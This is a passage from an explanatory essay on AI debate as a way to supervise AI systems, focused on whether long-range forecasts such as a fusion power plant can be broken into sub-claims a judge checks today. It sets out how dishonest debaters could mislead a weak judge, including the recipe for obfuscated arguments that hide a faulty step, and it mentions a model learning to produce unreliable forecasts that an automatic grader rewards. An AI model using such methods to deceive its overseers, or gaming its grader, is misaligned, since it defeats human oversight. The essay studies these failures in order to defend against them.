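# Breaking long-range forecasts into claims an AI debate judge can check today

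## How AI debate works and what a forecast asks of its judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, reads the exchange and decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted an alternative to training on human feedback, in which a person rewards the better of a model's answers, because it works only while the person can tell which answer is better. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy, where a reader who does not understand the science behind it has no good way to reward accuracy.

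Long-range forecasts are a hard case for debate because the judge has no answer to look up. Debaters might get around this by breaking the forecast into smaller claims the judge can check now, about the present, comparable past cases and what would probably follow from what. But each smaller claim may contain an error too slight to notice, and together these errors may make the forecast badly wrong.

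### The debate game

In AI debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and the systems are trained on the result. In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a false one, but experimenters often assign one debater the wrong answer to see whether the honest debater can win.

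Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. By then the judge has heard only one of many possible lines of argument, but each debater had an incentive to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

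A second example, about prime numbers, shows more exactly how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^20, which is about a million. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob points again, and after twenty halvings they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test.

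A decomposition is the set of smaller claims that stand in for a large one, together with the rule for combining them (here, addition). Each smaller claim is a sub-claim, and a sub-claim that goes to the judge without further division is a leaf. Irving and colleagues prove that a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one proposed solution can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify.

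The hope is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend whichever sub-claim the opponent attacks, while the opponent needs to find only one that fails. If so, honesty is the best strategy for both sides. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting, and they ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

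The debaters in that experiment could pick misleading pixels but could not forge them. The hope that debate favors honesty depends on every debate ending in similar evidence, which the judge can check and the debaters cannot forge. If the last number in the prime-counting debate could not be tested, the judge would have only Bob's accusation and Alice's denial, and the twenty rounds of halving would not have helped. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

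Debates need rules that make the debaters narrow their dispute to a claim the judge can check. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in 2019, describe debates between people about physics puzzles. In free-form exchanges, the dishonest debater dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak part of the argument. The researchers then required the debaters to choose one disputed claim and spend the next round on it alone, and the judge decided the whole debate on the final, very narrow round. The judge may still get the narrow claim wrong, which OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), lists among the method's limitations. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, still have to assume that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough.

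### What a forecast lacks

One forecasting question is whether a fusion power station will be selling electricity to a national grid by the end of 2045. Debaters can narrow this down much as they narrowed down the primes, but the last claim they reach will still be about an event that has not happened. Forecasters say that a question resolves when it receives its true answer, and this one may not resolve until 2045.

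Even then, one outcome would not reliably show the judge which forecaster is better. An event either happens or does not, and *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes that outcome as a single draw from a distribution. An event with a 70% chance fails to occur three times in ten, and each time that happens, a forecast of 60% looks better than the correct one. The judge would need many questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

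So the judge of a forecast has to decide which of two probabilities is better founded, rather than who is right about a fact. Irving and colleagues partly allow for this in the original proposal. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judges gave probabilities, so a confusing debate could end in low confidence. That protects the judge from false certainty, but it does not show whether the chance of fusion by 2045 is nearer 10% or 30%.

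Chance causes a further difficulty that Irving and colleagues left open. The halving trick also works for a simulation that runs forward in time by fixed rules. Alice states where things stand at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until only one step is in dispute. But if every step is partly random, Alice can choose outcomes that each look plausible alone but are extremely improbable as a sequence. A forecast twenty years ahead seems much closer to this case than to counting primes.

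Long-range forecasts also make training difficult. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that is rewarded, and it has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer immediately. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the usual form of this training as limited to tasks whose correct answers are known at training time. A ten-year forecast could be rewarded only after ten years, when the model that made it will almost certainly be obsolete.

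Developers can shorten the wait for answers by using events that have already happened but that the model has not read about. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, turned about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions about such events. They trained models on events up to April 2025 and tested them on events from May to August. But choosing only questions whose answers are already known can give those answers away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 the traveller could not yet know that it was no. The method also cannot supply answers about 2045, because no news article has yet reported what happened then.

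In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun imagines training a model whose developers can check its forecasts against reality only when they resolve within about a month. An automatic grader scores longer-range forecasts immediately. The model learns to make short-range forecasts that are dry and accurate, and long-range ones that are polished but unreliable. This is a thought experiment, but the mechanism seems plausible. A debate judge who cannot check the smallest claims in a long-range forecast would be the same kind of grader.

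### Probabilities, base rates and scores

With a few tools from probability, we can state what the judge could check instead of the outcome. The fusion figures below are invented for illustration.

A conditional probability is the chance of one event if another has happened. By the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If there is a 50% chance that some reactor produces surplus electricity by 2035, and in that case a 60% chance that construction of a full-size station starts by 2039, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the station, once under construction, has a 40% chance of opening by 2045, the chance that the forecast comes true by this route is 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12. Each figure that assumes the earlier events is a conditional step, and the whole sequence is a chain. A judge can check the multiplication immediately. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*,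 Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ask a model for each probability separately and measure how far the answers are from satisfying the product rule, though answers that satisfy it can still all be wrong.

The judge can use base rates to assess the individual figures. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. If 8 of 20 first-of-a-kind power stations opened within six years of the start of construction, the base rate is 40%. If the debaters instead count all large nuclear projects and find 3 in 30, it is 10%, and the forecast falls from 0.12 to 0.03. Weather forecasters also use the historical record as a benchmark. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, mention the record of 4 July temperatures in Seattle. A forecast based on that record is the same no matter how far ahead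 the date is, which makes base rates attractive for long-range questions, but it often gives little information about how one year will differ from another.

The Brier score measures how good a probability was once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles the figures, and reverse the sign.) Bosse and colleagues generated 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, of which about 29% resolved "yes". A forecaster who answered 29% every time would have scored roughly 0.21, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134.

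The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs. Someone who believes an event has a 0.7 probability expects a score of 0.21 from saying so and a worse score, 0.25, from exaggerating to 0.9. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the reward is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, the same person expects 0.58 from honesty and 0.70 from claiming certainty. Anyone who rewards debaters for their probabilities has to avoid such rules.

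The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if the event occurs and −1.20 if it does not, and higher scores are better. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certain forecasts. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a chance of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.98 and just under 1, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The difference matters for long chains, which often end in small probabilities.

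Suppose now that the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p. The amount by which the forecaster's logarithmic score falls short of a perfect forecaster's, on average, is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured here in nats. For q = 0.7 and p = 0.6, it is 0.022 nats.

The KL divergence also measures how strongly outcomes favour the better forecaster on average. Suppose the true chance is 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.6. If the event happens, the outcome favours the first forecaster by a ratio of 0.7 to 0.6. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.3 to 0.4, which favours the second. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios, and it adds up across independent questions. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to 3.0 nats, so it takes about 140 questions for the expected evidence to favour the better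 forecaster that strongly. The number of questions needed can differ greatly for errors of the same size in percentage points. If the true chance is 11% and the forecaster says 1%, the error is again ten points, but the divergence is 0.17 nats and about 18 questions are enough.

### Four positions

On the most hopeful view, the judge can assess a forecast without knowing the outcome. If every leaf is a present fact, a base rate or a conditional step, the judge can check each one today and use the product rule to calculate the forecast.

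The physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran suggest that a long argument can contain an error neither debater can locate. A judge faced with such an "obfuscated argument" might approve every individual claim and still accept a false forecast.

Buhl and colleagues rely on a form of debate in which one system proposes sub-claims and the other assigns probabilities to them. This form of debate is useful only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the sub-claims can change the conclusion only slightly. It should return no answer when an argument is not stable.

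Arun would still grade forecasts against real outcomes, but would give the model feedback sooner. The model would predict what its own forecast will be a month later and receive a reward for each such step. Only the last step would be scored against the real event.

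## The case that a forecast can be checked part by part today

Good forecasters divide a hard question into smaller ones, answer those from whatever evidence they can find, and combine the answers. The most hopeful position is that if AI debaters did the same in front of the judge, the judge could examine the smaller answers now instead of waiting years for the event.

### Fermi estimation and the superforecasters

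Fermi estimation is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to work out rough answers to questions that seem unanswerable. A standard exercise is to estimate how many piano tuners work in Chicago. Suppose the city has 2.5 million people and one piano for every 50 of them, which makes 50,000 pianos. If each piano needs one tuning a year and the job takes two hours, that is 100,000 hours of work. If a tuner works 1,600 hours a year, the city needs about 63 tuners. Someone who doubts the answer can look up the population, ask a tuner how long the job takes, and see that the number of pianos is a guess.

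The political scientist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments and studied the most accurate participants, whom he called superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock’s 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* summarises the advice that he and the journalist Dan Gardner drew from this work in their book *Superforecasting*. Much of that advice is about breaking questions into smaller ones, which Tetlock calls "Fermi-izing", as Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* explains.

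One example is whether French or Swiss investigators would find raised levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Gardner (2016), in *Superforecasting*, a set of lecture slides, starts with what a "yes" would require, rather than with the tempting, easier question of whether Israel would have poisoned him. Scientists would have to be able to detect polonium eight years after death, and the polonium would have to have got into the remains. Gardner lists three ways that could have happened, only one of which involves Israel: Israel poisoned Arafat, a Palestinian rival did, or someone planted the polonium.

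After splitting the question, superforecasters look for a base rate before they consider the details. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) illustrates this with the chance of a war between North and South Korea in the next ten years. The reviewer reckons that the two countries last fought about 50 years ago, so the chance per decade should not be much above 20%. The forecaster then adjusts that figure for present conditions, such as the current state of relations. Someone who starts from the impression that North Korea is "pretty crazy" might say 90%, and later adjustments are unlikely to bring that down far enough.

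Tetlock and Gardner also recommend separating what is knowable from what is not, so that the guesses are explicit. Splitting a question can also show forecasters that their own beliefs are inconsistent. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who gives an event a 10% chance without much thought. The expert then considers a related event, O, and estimates how likely the first event would be with O and without it. If O has a 40% chance, and the two estimates are 25% and 5%, the forecast should be 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13. (The 10% and 13% are Molly's; the other figures are invented.) A question like O, whose answer would noticeably change the forecast, is a crux.

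Whether all this makes forecasts more accurate is a matter for experiments. The claim here is that it makes them easier to inspect.

The case for checking a forecast part by part today is strongest for outcomes that require long preparation, because much of that preparation should be visible well in advance. A company that sells fusion power in 2039, for example, will probably need a site, a licence and a great deal of money by the early 2030s. The case is weaker for a distant election, whose winner may be someone nobody has heard of yet. Tetlock and Gardner's first piece of advice is to leave such "cloud-like" questions alone, and their example is trying to name the winner of a presidential election twelve years ahead.

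### A fusion plant before 2040

One example is the forecast that a fusion power plant will sell electricity to a public grid before 2040. The most natural chain of steps to that outcome follows the plans of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The company is building a demonstration machine called SPARC in Massachusetts and plans a 400-megawatt power plant, ARC, in Virginia. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the chance of a step given that the steps above it have happened.

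| Conditional step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Net power: SPARC yields net fusion energy by the end of 2029 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Licence: regulators license ARC by the end of 2031 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Finance: investors commit the money for ARC by the end of 2031 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Construction: builders finish ARC by the end of 2037 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Sale: ARC sells electricity to the grid before 2040 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

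Net fusion energy means generating more energy from fusion than it takes to sustain the process. Only the US National Ignition Facility has done this, using lasers rather than the magnets SPARC will use, as Shankland (2026) acknowledges on the company's own blog in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*. Shankland reports that the company has tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets, with nearly identical results, and that the machine should start operating within months. In August 2026 the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said it was "about 80% complete", according to Trabish (2026) in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*. The target for net energy is 2027, according to Zawya's *Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO*. An earlier account from MIT put the first plasma in 2026 and net energy "shortly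 after", so the schedule has slipped a little at most.

Even if SPARC succeeds, a large gap will remain, because it will not generate electricity. Gibney (2026) points out in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* that nobody has built a fusion reactor that runs continuously or produces surplus energy. The company says its published papers confirm that ARC would do both. David Hammer, a nuclear engineer at Cornell University, told The Debrief that a working reactor has to prove the modelling correct.

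Licensing looks easier. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to regulate fusion plants under its rules for byproduct materials, a category that includes radioactive substances used in medicine and industry. Fusion plants therefore don't have to meet the requirements for nuclear reactors, as World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026) explains. The NRC proposed detailed rules in February 2026 in *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). In August Tennessee licensed another company, Type One Energy, to operate a commercial fusion machine. The licence allows work to begin on the first phase of a project that starts with a prototype, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026).

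Proctor (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, reports that the company raised a new round of investment in July. The round brought its total to about $4 billion, out of more than $14 billion for the whole industry, according to Mumgaard in IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). In September, Mumgaard said the company was preparing to start construction in Virginia.

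The construction step has the lowest probability because the first plant of a new design often runs late. Decouple's *Ontario Power Generation (OPG) Acknowledges the West’s First SMR is Behind Schedule* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company admitted its new reactor at Darlington, in Canada, would miss both its opening date of October 2030 and its budget of C$7.7 billion. The engineering for the new design was not ready, although the factory that supplies the project was, according to Joule Post's *BWXT Finishes C$80 Million Cambridge Expansion as Darlington SMR Slips Past 2030* (2026). Darlington is a fission reactor, but the same problem could easily occur in fusion.

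For the last step, the company has already found buyers and applied for a grid connection. Google has agreed to take half of ARC's output, and the Italian energy company Eni has signed up as the second customer, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Fusion forward*. In spring 2026 the company applied to join PJM Interconnection's grid, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Going to the grid* allows four to six years from the start of PJM's studies to the first electricity. Scientific American's *Could fusion energy soon join the U.S. power grid?* also expects approval to take years, which would still leave plenty of time before 2040.

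The chain gives 12%, but this is the chance of success by one route. Type One Energy wants a 400-megawatt plant in full operation by 2034. Another American company, Helion, is putting up the buildings for its own plant, although Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that it has begun to hedge on its dates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody else succeeds in time if Commonwealth's route fails. The full forecast is then

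0.12 + 0.88 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21.

### Four kinds of leaf

If the judge questions any of these figures, the debaters can divide the step further until they reach the tree's leaves: present facts, base rates, conditional steps with no record, and the claim that the tree omits no route to the outcome.

Present facts are the easiest to check, because the judge can look them up. For example, a judge can check whether PJM has an application from Commonwealth, and can see how far the federal rule has got from the stages listed in NRC's *Fusion Machine Rulemaking Status*. Access to this sort of evidence seems to help. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast-Dojo* that searching dated news improved the Brier scores of all 12 AI models they tested, though only on questions that resolved within a year.

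The judge does have to notice which fact the evidence supports. A news report can show that Mumgaard called SPARC 80% complete, but not that he was right. Tony Roulstone, a nuclear engineer at Cambridge, warned in The Debrief that researchers at privately funded companies are under pressure to "claim things before the evidence is fully in place." A debater could also cite the Tennessee licence and truthfully tell the judge that a regulator has licensed a commercial fusion machine, and the judge might not realise that it is a different company's machine in a different state.

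Once the debaters agree on a reference class, the judge can check a base rate by counting cases. Agreement should be fairly easy for the grid connection. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told ABC17 News that connecting a fusion plant is not very different from connecting any other plant, so the judge could check how long ordinary plants of the same size have waited. Agreement is harder for licensing, because fusion plants will not go through the same process as fission reactors, which have a long record. Mumgaard objects to relying on the record at all and urges governments and investors to avoid "the fallacy that the past is prologue," which would leave the judge with no cases to count if the judge accepted the objection.

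Some conditional steps have no record behind them. The finance step is the chance that investors will pay for the plant, assuming that SPARC has worked and ARC has a licence. No company has been in that position. The debaters can cite relevant facts, such as the $4 billion already raised, and compare fusion with other expensive technologies that had just been shown to work, but someone still has to turn this evidence into a number. The judge can decide which debater argued better for 0.7 or 0.5, but cannot look up the answer.

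One good counterexample would refute the claim that no route is missing, but no amount of searching can prove it. If a debater left out Type One Energy, the opponent would only have to name the company and show the judge its licence. But if the opponent names no other route, there might still be one that neither debater has thought of. The dates in the table can also leave out a route. SPARC might miss its 2029 deadline, succeed in 2030, and still lead to a plant that opens in 2039. The chain counts this as a failure, so the 10% for other routes has to cover it. Forecasters can always complete the list by adding a branch for "anything else", but then somebody has to guess how likely that branch is.

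The table can also leave out an obstacle. It has no step for fuel, yet tritium, one of the two fuels in the most common fusion design, barely exists in nature, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. The last probability, 0.6, covers everything a finished plant still needs before it can sell electricity, so the omission is not strictly an error. But whoever chose 0.6 may have forgotten about tritium, and an opponent who remembers it can ask for a separate step.

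### A debate over one leaf

Suppose Alice argues for 32% and Bob for 21%. They use the same tree and agree on every figure except the one for construction, which Alice puts at 0.8 and Bob at 0.4, so that figure accounts for the whole difference. Molly recommends comparing trees like this to find out where two people disagree, and in a debate Bob can also use the comparison to decide which figure to challenge.

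Alice supports her 0.8 with a base rate. She lists 20 first-of-a-kind power stations, a class that both debaters accept, and tells the judge that builders finished 16 of them within six years. Bob answers that the true number is 8. For the other eight, he says, Alice has used the planned completion date instead of the real one. He picks one of the eight and gives the judge the owner's announcement that the station opened four years late. (The list is invented, but the mistake is a realistic one. Anybody who took Darlington's opening date from a document written before November 2026 would have a date that the owner has since abandoned.)

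The judge now only has to compare two dates for one power station. This takes no knowledge of plasma physics or energy finance, and the judge does not have to wait until 2040. If Bob is right about this station, he can go through the other seven in the same way. The base rate then falls to 8 in 20, the construction figure to 0.4, and the forecast to 21%.

Proponents of this view expect the same thing to happen to liars in general. If every leaf is correct and the judge combines them correctly, the forecast is correct, or at least as good as the evidence allows. So a debater who defends a bad forecast must have at least one bad leaf, which the opponent can find and point out to the judge, as in the prime-counting game.

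The argument is most convincing when the liar has to misstate something on record. Alice could have defended her position better by accepting that builders finished only 8 of the 20 stations and arguing that fusion is different. She might point out that ARC will not face the licensing process that delayed some of the fission plants on the list, or that modern computing has made engineering faster. Some of this could well be true, but it moves the dispute from a count to a conditional step, where the judge has to decide how much each difference matters. A liar has good reason to steer the debate towards leaves of this kind. An honest debater may sometimes have to do the same, because the record can be a poor guide to a new technology. The judge therefore cannot treat the move by itself as a sign of dishonesty.

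Defenders can accept this and still claim that the judge is better off. Suppose Bob and Alice had disagreed about finance instead, and neither could prove the other wrong. Bob puts it at 0.5 and Alice at 0.9. With the other figures fixed, the full forecast would be 18% on Bob's number and 24% on Alice's. Even if investors were certain to pay, it would reach only 26%. A judge with no opinion about investors could therefore reject a debater's claim of 50%, unless that debater also challenged another leaf. The judge would also know which part of the forecast rested on opinion, and could report a range instead of a single number.

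By the same calculation, an error about the other routes could matter much more. If the chance that somebody else succeeds were 30% instead of 10%, the forecast would rise from 21% to 38%, a far bigger change than the whole dispute over finance could produce. More than 50 companies are working on fusion, and the judge would have to estimate their combined chances, including those of companies that neither debater has mentioned.

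## The case that long arguments hide their faulty step

The hopeful view is right only if an honest debater can find the false leaf in a bad forecast. Bob could correct Alice's list of power stations because he knew which eight had opened late. If he had known only that her forecast was too high, he would have had to search the whole tree, and in a tree with thousands of leaves he might never have found the mistake.

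In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano report running into this problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no fix for it.

### Debates about floating ice

In these experiments, people who understood physics stood in for the AI systems, and people who did not acted as judges. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One of them asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

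The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they tended to rush. Barnes and colleagues then tried smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could talk to the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted dishonest debaters to be at an obvious disadvantage, which a small statistical edge for honesty would not have shown.

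The researchers ran debates, looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, and changed the rules to prevent them. In August 2020 Barnes invited outsiders to look for flaws in the rules, and considered offering prizes for dishonest wins.

### The rules they added

Making the debaters spend each round on one disputed claim stopped the dishonest side from dodging questions, but it left other ways to cheat. A debater could make several true claims that misled the judge only when taken together. The opponent had to attack a single claim, and none of them was false. So the researchers added another question to every round: which side's conclusion do these answers support? Either debater could choose to pursue it. In the fusion debate, Bob could use this question to object that Alice's table leaves out an obstacle.

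Cross-examination keeps a debater from switching between meanings of an ambiguous term. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The debater took "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the opponent denied that it displaced more water, and the ice and air together if the opponent denied that the tub would overflow. With cross-examination, the researchers would save a copy of an AI debater each time it made a statement, and the opponent could later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. In a debate between people, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer instead. A debater could easily switch meanings in a forecast too. "Builders finish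 ARC" could mean that the buildings are complete when the debater defends the construction step, and that the reactor has passed its tests when the debater defends the sale step.

Debaters also lose a small part of their score whenever they choose which claim to pursue. Otherwise a dishonest debater could force a draw by repeatedly steering towards pointless questions. Barnes explained in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that an honest debater can accept several of these penalties, because the chosen claims lead to a real mistake and the resulting win is worth more than the points lost.

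Debates about probabilities needed their own rules. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the better answer once the truth is known, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a proper scoring rule, and the debaters aim for the highest average score instead of the most wins. Under the logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 more than the honest one in those 98 cases but 5.3 less in the other two, so the honest debater has the higher average.

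When one debater makes a series of claims, both debaters must give each claim's probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. Suppose the dishonest case rests on claims A and B, and the honest debater is sure that they are not both true but cannot tell which is false. If the honest debater gave each claim 50%, the judge might multiply the two and conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. Under the rule, the honest debater gives A 50% and gives B 0% if A is true, so the product is zero. A chain of conditional steps already works this way, so a debate about a forecast could adopt the rule with almost no extra work.

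Most of these rules do little to help an honest debater who does not know where the mistake is. Barnes and colleagues describe how Barnes had this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction both jets must travel equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong but could not say which step was at fault. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but only by weighing one whole argument against the other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

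### A recipe for an argument nobody can fault

Barnes and Christiano worked out how to produce such arguments on purpose. The debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it makes the answer much easier to defend. The debater claims that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these claims the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has many false assumptions to draw on.

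Formal logic shows why this works. Let F be a false statement that the dishonest debater has to defend. "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", and logicians count it as false only when A is true and F is false. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F

Together these claims prove F, so one of them must be wrong. Claim 1 is wrong if A is false, and claim 2 is wrong if A is true.

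To defend claim 1, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and to defend claim 2 a third, C. That gives four leaves.

| Leaf | What the debater claims | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| 1.2 | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| 2.1 | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| 2.2 | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

Leaves 1.1 and 1.2 together prove claim 1, and leaves 2.1 and 2.2 together prove claim 2. Suppose A is true. Then 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, because an "if… then" statement with a true conclusion is always true. But A ⇒ F is false, so 2.1 is false if C is true, and 2.2 is false if C is false. Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, so 2.1 and 2.2 are both true. The false leaf is 1.1 if B is true and 1.2 if B is false. Exactly one leaf is false in every case. If A, B and C are independent, each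 leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one.

Neither debater knows which leaf is false, and the dishonest one does not need to know. Each further level doubles the number of leaves, but only one is false. With ten levels and 1,024 leaves, an honest debater who has to guess at every fork will reach the false leaf about once in a thousand debates. Bob did not have to guess in the prime-counting game, because he knew which half was wrong at each of the twenty forks.

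Bob would lose that advantage if he could count exactly only over short ranges and had to estimate the rest, a case Barnes and colleagues had already described. Suppose both debaters can count the primes exactly in a block of 1,024 numbers, and Alice's total for the first 1,024 blocks, about a million numbers, is 16 too high. She estimates the count for each half and adds about 8 to each, then splits the excess the same way at each later halving. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so he picks at random. After ten halvings they reach a single block, which Bob can count exactly. But if only 16 of the 1,024 blocks are wrong, by one prime each, there is a 1 in 64 chance that he has reached one of them.

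Barnes and Christiano believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including questions about a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except by looking at every claim in the argument tree.

Barnes told Filan that the researchers had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can hide a faulty step in a long argument. They had made up a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone could get good at it with practice. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told "not systematically", and that AI systems might be better than people at building these arguments.

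### Why an honest argument can look the same

The judge could reject any long argument that the opponent says contains a mistake, but then honest debaters would lose too. An honest argument on a hard question may also have many steps that all need to be right, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them must be wrong but the argument is too long to search. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct if it is obfuscated.

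Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out the honest arguments for two of the physics questions as trees. One tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The writer of the iceberg tree expected the honest side to lose if the judge ruled on one node, because the argument there relied on Wikipedia quotations that might not exist.

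The debaters disagreed only slightly over the leaves. In the largest disagreement, one side gave a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the honest debater gives a leaf 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%, the honest answer has the better expected logarithmic score only if the leaf is at least 98.9% likely. Few people without training in physics could be that sure of a statement about buoyancy. Yet thirty independent doubts of 4% each are enough to make the whole argument look more likely wrong than right.

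Honest debaters often have to give arguments that differ from their real reasons for holding a belief, so such a difference doesn't reliably identify an obfuscated argument. For example, a physicist may reach an answer by a shortcut that rests on experience, then have to replace the shortcut with a long explanation for the judge.

Sometimes the judge can tell a sound argument from one with a hidden mistake. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and its square root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. (Barnes and Christiano's version leaves out the square root limit. Without it, the honest debater would know which claim to attack, because one of the factors must be larger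 than the square root.) The honest debater can reply with a standard test showing that the number is not prime, and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater may say that this proof contains a hidden mistake too. But checking a proof of that length is far easier than finding the factors, so if nobody can point to a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, but they worried about subjects in which the judge has no such sense of what should be easy to check. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument in mechanics might look fishy to her, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

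### Suggested ways out

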